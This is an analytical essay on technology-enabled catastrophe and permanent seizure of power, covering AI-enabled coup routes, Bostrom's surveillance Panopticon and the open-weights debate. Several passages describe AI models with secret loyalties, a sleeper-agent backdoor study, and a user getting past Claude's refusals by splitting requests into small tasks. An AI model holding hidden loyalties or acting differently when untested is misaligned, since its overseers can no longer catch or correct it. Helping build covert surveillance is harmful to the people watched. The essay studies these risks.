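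Nuclear war alone would probably not cause extinction. According to Breakthrough Journal, a 2025 RAND Corporation study ruled out extinction because there are too few usable warheads, but allowed for hundreds of millions or perhaps billions of deaths. ÓhÉigeartaigh worries more about combinations of disasters. A world recovering from nuclear war would struggle to contain a pandemic, and a pandemic that kept enough people from work could cut off food, water and power. Even so, he thinks it would be very hard for several disasters together to cause total extinction.

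An attack could also do lasting harm through the government's response. On 27 February 1933 a Dutch arsonist burned the German parliament building, killing nobody. The next day the Nazis, who were already in office, used the fire to justify a decree suspending civil liberties, which stayed in force until 1945. Most emergency measures are far milder and many expire, but an attack that killed millions would give any government that wanted permanent powers a much better excuse. The result would be an existential catastrophe only if it ended in permanent lock-in.

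### How far forecasters disagree

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity up to 2100. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen fell from 0.1 to 0.01 percent over the tournament, while the experts' rose from 0.7 to 1 percent, widening the gap from sevenfold to a hundredfold. The organisers did not let the participants debate this question because they feared spreading dangerous ideas.

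*We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* points out that the "experts" were 12 graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology, drawn from a group that already worried about existential risk. Their answers are also inconsistent. They put the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic at 0.8 percent and the chance of extinction from one at 1 percent, although any pandemic that caused extinction would also be catastrophic. Unless different students answered the two questions, at least one rated extinction as more likely than catastrophe.

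More recent studies cover smaller disasters and shorter periods, which people can judge better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The experts thought the risk would rise substantially if AI models passed certain tests. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would still have to be 12,000 times deadlier to reach Bostrom's threshold.

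Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts gave AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical precautions, and also gave the centralisation of power more than 10 percent.

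These figures are far higher than the superforecasters' 0.01 percent, but "catastrophic" in this study could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a comparable scale. Ten cyberattacks as costly as NotPetya would reach the financial threshold without killing anyone. The experts also gave all 24 risks in the study more than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe even with precautions. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be over 70 percent. The risks overlap heavily, so the combined chance would be lower, but the experts still seem to have either expected a very bad few years or used the top of the scale too freely.

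## How technology helps a few people seize or keep power

A small group could also do existential harm by taking over a government and never giving up power. Technology could help by giving the group better weapons or by doing the work of people whose cooperation rulers have always needed.

### Orwell's rule

Two months after Hiroshima, George Orwell asked in *You and the Atom Bomb* how difficult the new weapon was to make. He recalled a rumour that once physicists had split the atom, almost anybody would be able to do it, so "some lonely lunatic in a laboratory" might blow up civilisation. But President Truman's remarks suggested that only three or four countries had enough industry to build a bomb.

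Orwell argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple, though he admitted that this rule had exceptions. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. Only a large industrial state can make a tank, but rebels can usually get rifles.

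Because atomic bombs were costly and hard to make, George Orwell forecast a world of two or three super-states that would agree never to use them on one another and would threaten people who could not retaliate. He thought the result might be "an epoch as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity". He also considered a bomb as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock, much like Bostrom's "easy nukes". He thought such a bomb might have brought back barbarism but might also have ended the centralised police state.

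The Soviet Union got the bomb within a few years, as Orwell expected, and the great powers have not fought another world war. He thought the outlook for subject peoples had become even more hopeless, but the European empires broke up over the next three decades. United Nations membership has grown from 51 in 1945 to 193 today. Orwell also did not consider what would happen if one of the super-states collapsed, as the Los Angeles Times observed in *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013).

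### Quigley's longer history

The Georgetown historian Carroll Quigley traced the same idea through several thousand years in *Weapons Systems and Political Stability*, unfinished at his death in 1977. He paid more attention than Orwell to who could use a weapon well. According to a review on the blog Subrealism (2017), he distinguished weapons for amateurs, which could encourage democracy, from weapons for specialists. *Weapons and Freedom* (Saint-Andre, 2004) summarises his account of the ancient world. Before about 3000 BC, weapons were simple, everyone could have them, and people were mostly free. The best weapons then became so expensive that only an elite could own them, around the time the first empires arose.

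The first three columns below come from the last four rows of a table of the later periods in the book's foreword, which the blog Isegoria reproduces. The fourth column lists cases that do not fit.

| Period | Weapons | Politics | Awkward cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1200–1520 | Mercenary men-at-arms and bowmen | Feudal monarchy | Orwell called the longbow democratic |
| 1520–1800 | Mercenary muskets, pikes and artillery | Dynastic monarchy | Orwell credited the musket with the American and French revolutions |
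| 1800–1935 | Mass armies of citizen soldiers | Democracy | Napoleon, the Russian tsars, Stalin and Hitler |
| 1935 onwards | Armies of specialists | Managerial bureaucracy | There are several times as many democracies now as in 1935 |

Orwell associated the musket with citizens fighting a king, while Quigley associated it with soldiers hired by one. Royal armies had used flintlock muskets for most of a century before the American Revolution, so a cheap, simple gun was not enough to bring down a monarchy.

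Expensive weapons don't reliably predict despotism either. Atomic bombs are very expensive, yet at least five of the nine states that have them (the United States, Britain, France, India and Israel) hold competitive elections. Cheap weapons have also helped would-be despots. The Khmer Rouge fought as guerrillas before taking over Cambodia in 1975, and about a quarter of the population died under their rule.

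In 1961, Quigley hoped that somebody would invent weapons cheap and easy enough to use that guerrillas would become unbeatable, and that this would revive democracy, in a passage quoted at the start of an Independent Institute essay on firearms (1983). Guerrillas won in Algeria in 1962 and later in Vietnam, but both countries became one-party states. In 1989, by contrast, crowds in Eastern Europe, mostly without weapons, brought down governments that had tanks and a nuclear-armed protector.

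The price of weapons still matters, because people without them can seldom beat an army that is willing to shoot. But Orwell's rule ignores whether the army is willing. The communist governments that fell in Eastern Europe in 1989 had the means to stay in power, but Moscow would not send troops to save them, and most of their own security forces did not fire.

### The people who can refuse

A ruler needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the state and workers to produce its wealth, and any of them can refuse. In March 1920 rebel troops seized Berlin on behalf of Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician. The soldiers obeyed, but civil servants would not carry out his orders, workers went on a general strike, and Kapp gave up after four days. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament building,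 and the coup collapsed within three days.

A coup therefore resembles the risk chain that a bioterrorist faces, with other people's consent as some of the steps. Suppose that a plot needs ten commanders and that each has an 80 percent chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten will is

0.8¹⁰ = 0.107, or about 11 percent.

If machines take over the work of seven of them, the plotters need only three people, and the chance rises to 0.8³, or about 51 percent. There are also seven fewer people who might warn somebody.

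Military commanders watch one another and try to guess who will win, so both refusal and obedience tend to spread. Automated forces would be an extreme case, because ten thousand drones running the same software would all follow an illegal order or all reject it, depending on their design. If designed well, they could be a better safeguard against such orders than human soldiers, who sometimes do fire on crowds, but a bad design would remove that safeguard from the whole force at once.

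Automated weapons would also break Orwell's rule that cheap weapons favor democracy. A small drone costs far less than a tank, but one person might eventually command a thousand drones without needing the thousand willing people it takes to fire a thousand rifles.

The same reasoning applies to Kaczynski's point about work. Rulers whose wealth came from machines would have little to fear from strikers or taxpayers, though no government is close to that position today.

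### Three routes to a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the most detailed account of how a few people could use AI to take over a country in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought. They assume AI systems that are more capable than humans across a broad range of work, and argue that a very small group, or even one person, could then seize power in an established democracy. They describe three routes:

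- A head of state or military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to that one person. The replacement could be gradual and could look like an ordinary effort to save money.
- People inside an AI project build systems with a secret loyalty to themselves. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup after the army had deployed them.
- A few senior people in a company or government have exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design. They use it to gain power step by step until they can take over.

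The members of a small malign group of this kind could be employees with authorised access, as Bruce Ivins was if the FBI was right that he sent the anthrax letters. The second and third routes involve the same kind of insider at an AI company. Very few people need to take part, because whatever they put into a model is also in every copy of it.

Some evidence suggests that a secret loyalty is technically possible. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A model that helped to overthrow a government would have to recognise a far more complicated situation than a date, but the experiment shows that testers can miss behaviour that appears only under conditions they have not tried.

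Companies often withhold their strongest models from the public to guard against misuse, but this makes the third route easier because it gives a few employees and partners abilities that nobody else has.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, check them for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several institutions. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a plot inside one company could corrupt only part of an army. All of this has to happen before the government depends on the systems, because a leader who already commands an automated army has little reason to accept an audit of it.

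*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the 2025 paper that imagined a faster Cuban missile crisis, adds further mechanisms. A foreign government or other hackers could take over an automated army instead of merely disabling it. If robots could build more robots, a company at the technological frontier might create an army from scratch. If workers' share of income fell, more wealth would go to owners of land and capital, and people would find it harder to regain influence by earning money.

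### Does a head start last?

Several of these scenarios assume that whoever gets powerful AI first can stay ahead. Bostrom has suggested that one country might use a breakthrough to subjugate the rest of the world. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that modern communications make it highly implausible that anyone could keep a breakthrough to themselves for long enough to do this. The history of the atomic bomb supports him, since the United States was the only country that had it for four years and did not conquer the world.

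The answer depends on how growth behaves. If two economies each grow by 3 percent a year and one is a year ahead, it is always 3 percent larger. The arithmetic changes if growth itself keeps accelerating. In a toy example, an economy's size after t periods is e^(t²), and the leader is one period ahead. The leader is then larger by a factor of

e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1),

which is 20 after one period and 148 after two. The gap widens although both economies are on exactly the same path.

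No modern economy has grown like this, and the example leaves out theft, copying and trade, which help followers catch up. Followers could also attack while they were still strong enough. Caplan's doubt looks reasonable for any technology that spreads at the usual speed, but it would be much less convincing if AI began to do most of the research that improves AI.

### One consultant and 25 million SIM cards

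Coups of this kind are still hypothetical, but governments already use AI to watch their opponents. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July, including a trend of state agencies using Claude "in place of an engineering workforce".

The clearest case is in Mali, whose military rulers took power in coups in 2020 and 2021. A single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant working with the state intelligence service, used the model to build a platform called Lakana 360. It covers all three national mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards, and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match individuals against the national biometric register.

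Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had that requirement removed from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number. The system also keeps data indefinitely. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not shut down the platform, which runs on the agency's own machines with a different AI model.

For comparison, the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 to watch some 16 million people, or one for every 180, besides its many informers. This comparison overstates how much staff the system saves, since the Malian agency still needs officers to read the dossiers and make arrests, but it does need fewer engineers and analysts. Skilled engineers asked to build such a system might have refused or told a journalist, and a small agency might not have found enough of them.

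Other cases show savings of the same kind:

- A Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious groups once had many teams of analysts. It now has a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.
- An Iranian organisation analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts to monitor. It claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year.
- A Chinese operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to approach possible informants in Syria in the local dialect, as part of an effort to infiltrate Uyghur fighters there.

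Claude sometimes refused, which makes these cases an early test of whether AI can replace the human check. It declined requests for help with covert interrogation and rejected nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, who got further by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. In China it refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but a user who tried again obtained guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". An official who refuses an order may resign or warn the target, whereas a user refused by a model can rephrase the request or switch to a model without such limits.

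Like Anthropic's hacking cases, these cases cannot show how common such work is. They also do not show how many arrests followed. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Axios in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without much changing whom governments target. The agencies did not need Anthropic's strongest models for any of this work. Cheaper surveillance matters most in countries where cost had limited it, which is more likely to be true of Mali than of China.

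### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

A country can recover from a 30-year dictatorship, so a dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe only if it covered most of humanity and lasted almost forever. Caplan accepts that totalitarian rule would probably not cause extinction, but suggests that an eternity of it might be worse than extinction.

He defines a totalitarian regime as one that tries to remake human behaviour, with an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy and the media. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the 20th century. They also handle other dangers badly, because their subjects are afraid to pass on bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

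Caplan asks whether the totalitarian regimes of Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Maoist China were bound to be short-lived or ended by chance. Nazi Germany lost a war that it need not have started, while Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their successors then relaxed the system, although it had been most secure when it was starving millions of people. Caplan attributes the change to new leaders who were unwilling to keep doing what the system required. Party officials had lost faith in it after seeing that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

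A regime can stop its officials from comparing it with other countries by cutting itself off, but it then falls behind its rivals and may become easy to conquer. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals and no outside world for its officials to envy, so it could stagnate without that risk.

Caplan therefore doubts that better surveillance of the public would make totalitarian rule last longer. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid. The main danger to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party. He worries more about technologies that could find or subdue these sceptics, such as brain scans, genetic tests for independent-mindedness and drugs that make people docile, and about technologies that could keep a leader alive indefinitely. He also notes that technology can work against a regime, as when photocopiers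 and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain to organise.

The Iranian cases suggest that governments will use the new tools on their own officials as well. Anthropic found evidence that the two units it investigated had vetted candidates for official positions. Someone working alongside one of them was preparing propaganda for the Supreme Leader's succession.

AI might also solve the problem of succession more directly. *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (Clare, 2024), an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, considers the possibility that a regime could encode its ideology and aims in an AI system that outlives its founders. The regime could keep a snapshot of a loyal model and replace its automated officials with fresh copies whenever they began to drift from its aims. Human institutions preserve constitutions and scriptures for centuries, but people reinterpret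 them, and identical copies of a model would reinterpret the regime's ideology much less.

### Could one last a thousand years?

The historical record alone gives almost no reason to expect a regime to last 1,000 years. Nazi rule lasted 12 years, Soviet totalitarianism about 36 if it ended with Stalin, and Mao's rule 27. That is three endings in 75 years of rule, or a 4 percent chance of ending in any given year. North Korea, a closed state that the Kim family has ruled since 1948, has survived two successions, and including it lowers the rate to about 2 percent. At that rate, a regime would have less than one chance in 100 million of lasting 1,000 years.

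For a dictatorship to have even odds of lasting that long, its yearly chance of ending would have to be about 0.07 percent, roughly 30 times lower than the starting rate. Anyone who worries about a permanent dictatorship must believe that new technology, or the absence of rivals, could make that much difference. The starting rate is very rough because it comes from only four regimes, none of which had AI or ruled the world.

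Clare thinks a single totalitarian power is unlikely to dominate the globe, but still considers the risk significant. Such a regime would first have to take over a large part of the world, and then eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance and social change. AI might help with each, but failure at any one could end the regime. Even an automated state would need someone with the authority to repair and update its systems, and that person, or a successor, could decide to change them.

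Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. Spread evenly, that is about one in 200 per century, some 36 times the extinction risk that Millett and Snyder-Beattie derived from their terrorism curve. Both figures are guesses, and if the regime fell after 1,000 years, humanity might still have most of its future ahead.

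His conditional estimates are more informative because they show what he thinks matters. If the number of independent countries does not fall, his estimate drops to 0.1 percent. If it falls to one, his estimate rises to 25 percent. Combined with his overall estimate of 5 percent, this implies that he gives a single world state at most a 20 percent chance, since 20 percent of 25 percent is 5 percent. He expects any such state to begin as a democracy, and one of the routes to it that worries him most is an exaggerated fear of some other catastrophe.

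## Whether stopping small groups requires concentrating power

A plague released by a handful of attackers could easily cause the kind of fear that Caplan thought might lead to a world government. Bostrom thinks protecting civilisation against every technology of this kind would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance, which no society has ever had.

Bostrom thinks some dangers would need both. If one malicious act could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger everyone. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if the country is well governed and refuses only because its constitution protects privacy. By his argument, one superpower strong enough to impose the system on everyone else would also be enough.

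### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom calls his imagined version of such policing the "High-tech Panopticon", after an 18th-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate. In it, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record constantly. AI programs classify what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, an officer reviews the recording and can question the wearer, send a drone or the police, or order an arrest. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, and people and programs check the officers for abuse.

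Bostrom says that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. For today's population of about 8.3 billion, the bill would be

$140 × 8.3 billion = $1.16 trillion a year,

or just under 1 percent of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. (In 2019, when he published the paper, it would have been about 1.2 percent at market exchange rates, so his figure held only after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries.) Governments spent more than twice as much on their armed forces in 2024. Bostrom thinks the system could even save money by reducing ordinary crime, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

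Wrongful accusations are a bigger problem. Bostrom expects that after attackers had destroyed a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters worldwide, that ratio would allow 800,000 innocent prisoners, or about one person in 10,000. A system that wrongly accused one person in 1,000 would imprison 8.3 million innocent people, more than 1,000 for each plotter.

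The system might also have to exist before anybody needs it, because it would take many years to build and a blogger could publish a dangerous method within days of its discovery. Governments could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but Bostrom admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and would carry a risk even if nobody intended to activate it fully. He argues that a careful project started in calm times might still prevent a worse one started in a panic.

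He also suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before the system operates, and letting officials see only the information they need. Suppose there are five bodies, each with a one in ten chance of falling under a would-be dictator's control. If those chances are independent, the would-be dictator would control all five in only one in 100,000 cases. But if each body independently approved 95 percent of justified requests, the police would fail to get permission 23 percent of the time, which is a lot when one plotter could kill millions. The bodies would also stop being independent if one government appointed all their leaders.

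Bostrom leaves most of the downsides aside but warns readers not to infer that he considers them weak. He does not judge whether the world should build such a system.

### A break-even test

Suppose that small groups have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any decade, and that central control would cut this to 0.5 percent. If a permanent dictatorship would be exactly as bad as the catastrophe, control is worth having only if it adds less than 1.5 percentage points to the risk of lock-in per decade. (This ignores money, lost privacy and everyday abuse, which count against control, and any fall in ordinary crime, which counts in its favour.)

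If a new government took over the system every five years, no more than about one government in 130 could use it to seize power permanently. Elected governments have turned into dictatorships more often than that, but none of those dictatorships has been permanent. Nobody knows how many would have become permanent if they had inherited a working Panopticon.

The 2 percent figure is invented. The table replaces it with two estimates of extinction or existential catastrophe from earlier literature, and keeps the assumption that control removes three-quarters of the risk.

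| Risk estimate | Risk per decade without control | Most lock-in risk that control could add |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 2% | 1.5 points |
| Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics | 0.34% | 0.25 points |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie's terrorism curve | 0.0014% | 0.001 points |

Caplan gave a 25 percent chance of a long-lasting totalitarian world government in the next 1,000 years if the number of independent countries fell to one. Spread evenly, that is about 0.29 percentage points a decade. At that rate, central control would remove much more risk than it added in the first row, add slightly more than it removed in the second, and add more than 250 times as much as it removed in the third. Ord's figure also includes accidents and state weapons, which surveillance of the public might do little to prevent, so the second row overstates the benefit of control. Caplan's figure may be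 too low for a world state that had a Panopticon, although he doubted that totalitarian regimes stayed in power by watching the public.

The assumption that the two outcomes are equally bad matters as much as the probabilities. A pandemic that killed 15 percent of humanity would meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The survivors could probably rebuild, whereas lock-in by definition allows no recovery. If lock-in were ten times as bad as the catastrophe, the limit in the invented example would fall from 1.5 points to 0.15.

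Nobody knows how much risk central control would remove. It would do least against people inside the system, such as government scientists and surveillance officers. Also, if only 90 percent of the world's people lived under surveillance, attackers could move to the remaining countries, and the watched 90 percent would face the risk of dictatorship while gaining little protection.

Reasonable guesses at these numbers give opposite answers about whether central control is worthwhile, so we can't use them to settle the question. By this calculation, though, a person who supports central control must believe both that the risk from small groups is large and that future rulers would almost never abuse the system.

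### Abuse and single points of failure

Governments have abused much weaker surveillance systems. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran a secret programme to disrupt domestic political groups. It bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and sent him an anonymous letter that he took as encouragement to kill himself. The policy analyst Julian Sanchez, whom Bostrom quotes, imagines cameras in homes that officials can switch on only with a warrant. Even if officials obeyed the law for years, the cameras would be hard to remove and would be available to any later government that panicked or meant harm.

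The benefits of surveillance can also be smaller than officials expect. In 2014 a US government oversight board reviewed the NSA's mass collection of Americans' phone records and could not find a single case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Phone records reveal much less than a camera around everybody's neck, so this is weak evidence about the Panopticon, but it is a good reason not to assume that more surveillance always means fewer attacks.

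A world government would also be a single point of failure. Suppose each of 190 independent governments had a 5 percent chance of becoming totalitarian in a given decade. About ten would do so, and people elsewhere could shelter refugees, resist and show that another system works. One world government with the same 5 percent chance would expose the same share of humanity to tyranny on average, but if it became totalitarian, there would be no other countries where people could do these things. Bostrom accepts that this could mean "game over for political progress".

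The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson give a broader theory of why such power is dangerous in their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*. They argue that liberty depends on a balance between state and society. People live in fear of violence or under rigid customs that substitute for law where the state is too weak, and in fear of their rulers where society cannot control a strong state. Liberty survives in the narrow corridor between these conditions, where the state is capable and citizens are organised enough to restrain it. Both sides have to keep growing stronger to stay in balance. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place.

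By this standard the Panopticon is worse than an ordinary increase in state power, because it would also weaken society. Nobody could plan a strike, organise a protest or speak to a journalist unobserved.

The theory also partly supports Bostrom. A country that lost a city every few years would hardly be free, and its citizens might turn to anyone who promised safety. Acemoglu and Robinson's argument therefore favours a stronger state only where courts, legislatures, newspapers and voters gain strength with it. The argument is a weak guide because nobody can measure how wide the corridor is. The history it draws on also includes no weapon that would let one person kill millions, so it cannot show that a balance between state and society would be enough to stop such a person.

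These are also only the familiar dangers of strong government, and Hanson thinks Bostrom should have looked for unfamiliar ones as well.

### Screening orders, vetting staff and checking customers

Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures. Governments could track dangerous materials and equipment, check the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories, require suppliers to know who their customers are, and protect whistleblowers. He would also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines.

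Most of the large companies that make DNA to order already screen both sequences and customers, as members of a consortium founded in 2009. Membership is voluntary in most countries, and a company that spends money on screening competes with companies that do not. Hart reports in The Verge that in 2026 the heads of rival AI companies, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, asked Congress to regulate companies that sell synthetic genetic material.

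Vetting targets insiders. The United States tightened it after the anthrax letters of 2001, and the FBI now checks everyone who handles the most dangerous pathogens. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts concluded in 2011 that Bruce Ivins's psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the Army had known about it. If the FBI was right that Ivins sent the letters, better vetting might have stopped the deadliest biological attack in American history. Vetting will miss people who hide their problems, as the Germanwings co-pilot Andreas Lubitz did, and those who develop them later.

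These measures also change the break-even test, because drastic control should be judged by how much risk it removes after governments have adopted them. If half of the 2 percent risk comes from poorly resourced attackers who would have to buy DNA, and screening stops nine in ten of them, the total risk falls to 1.1 percent. A Panopticon that brings the risk down to 0.5 percent then removes 0.6 points instead of 1.5, so the lock-in risk worth accepting also falls to 0.6 points.

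Bostrom replies that narrower measures protect against only some inventions, perhaps only for a while. They would be useless in his "easy nukes" world. That is correct, but nobody knows of a technology like that, whereas scientists can already list many of the pathogens they worry about. Targeted controls also carry some risk of concentrating power. If only a few companies could make DNA, a government could use those companies to favour some researchers over others, and scientists in poor countries might wait longer or pay more. These harms would be real, but much less serious than permanent dictatorship.

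### How far open-weight models lag behind

The dispute over AI models is the main current example of this trade-off. A company that runs a model on its own computers can check customers, monitor their requests, ban them and withdraw the model. If it publishes the model's weights, the parameters that determine how the model behaves, it permanently loses these options. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, therefore describes the risk of misuse from releasing a dangerous model as irreversible.

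The time defenders have to prepare is the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in hacking tests in July 2026, the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months for most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, puts the lag for hacking at six to seven months in October 2026.

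Estimates of the lag in general ability are mostly shorter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the most recent figures and compares models' scores on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

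| Source | Date | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months |

The table shows no clear trend, partly because each group measures something different. Mozilla calculates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag grew from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, so relying on this projection would be unwise.

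The lag is longer in practice. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open models could be further behind the leading laboratories. Few people can run the largest open models themselves. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that one version of Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla's setup for running it uses at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on one chip scores 23 points below the top of the index. A lone attacker could rent computers, but the rental company could check its customers, which gives governments another narrow control.

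The lag is already short enough to matter for defence. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026 reports suggested that US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft (2026) posted on its website. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X, according to Fortune (2026). By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI.

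The signatories' strongest argument is that concentrating advanced AI in a few companies' closed systems would make those companies single points of failure. Hackers can break into them, and their models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Open models let many researchers look for faults, and allow organisations to control their own data without depending on one supplier. The signatories accept that a developer cannot recall a model after release, but think defenders need tools as good as the attackers'.

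One route to an AI-enabled coup depends on a few people having exclusive access to the most capable systems. If everyone else is only three months behind, that exclusive access lasts a much shorter time. Open models still don't make people equal, because a company with a million chips can do far more with the same model than a newspaper or an opposition party with a few dozen. Dictators can download open models too. Anthropic could ban the consultant who was building Mali's surveillance platform, but nobody can ban someone from using a model that runs on their own computers.

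Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that Anthropic had not signed. Three days after the letter, Amodei published a reply for Anthropic, saying that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models. He said that banning American businesses from using them would not stop terrorists, who are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses. He is more worried about authoritarian governments building the most powerful AI, whether or not they publish it.

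Amodei instead wants the United States to keep advanced chips out of China, act against the large-scale use of American models' outputs to train rivals (called distillation), and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He concedes that the tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

His best argument is that the same tool can help attackers more than defenders. He fears that someone with a capable enough model could quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years. The signatories discuss cyberattacks but not biological weapons, so they do not answer this argument. Their claim that openness helps defenders is much stronger for software than for biology.

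Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and many other signatories build products on open models. The Next Web calls Amodei's position coherent but "extremely convenient". It also reports that the White House has accused Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. These interests explain why the companies chose their sides, but they do not show which argument is right.

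Mandatory testing also raises the question of a ban again, because a government would have to forbid the release of any open-weight model that failed. A Chinese company could publish such a model anyway, so an American test would bind only American companies.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander takes a position between the two in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He thinks open models could determine whether people own their tools or depend on a few corporations. He doubts that openness can last, but would wait for a small disaster to prove it, because governments dislike preparing for threats and react strongly after one strikes. He argues that AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, and that a few deaths would be enough to bring in strict controls.

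Alexander admits that attacks may be too rare to give this warning. If AI doubled attackers' effectiveness every four months, they would go from twice to 1,000 times as effective in about three years. At the past rate of one fatal bioterrorist attack in about 40 years, the chance of seeing another during those three years is 7 percent. Even if attacks became ten times as common, the chance would be only about 50 percent. He expects hacking to provide an earlier warning, which is plausible, but a law passed after that warning would not remove copies of AI models that people had already downloaded.

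### Washington's control over new models

While companies argued about open models, the US government sought more control over closed ones. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs officials to set up a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. Officials can also help choose the trusted partners, but the order gives no criteria for doing so, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

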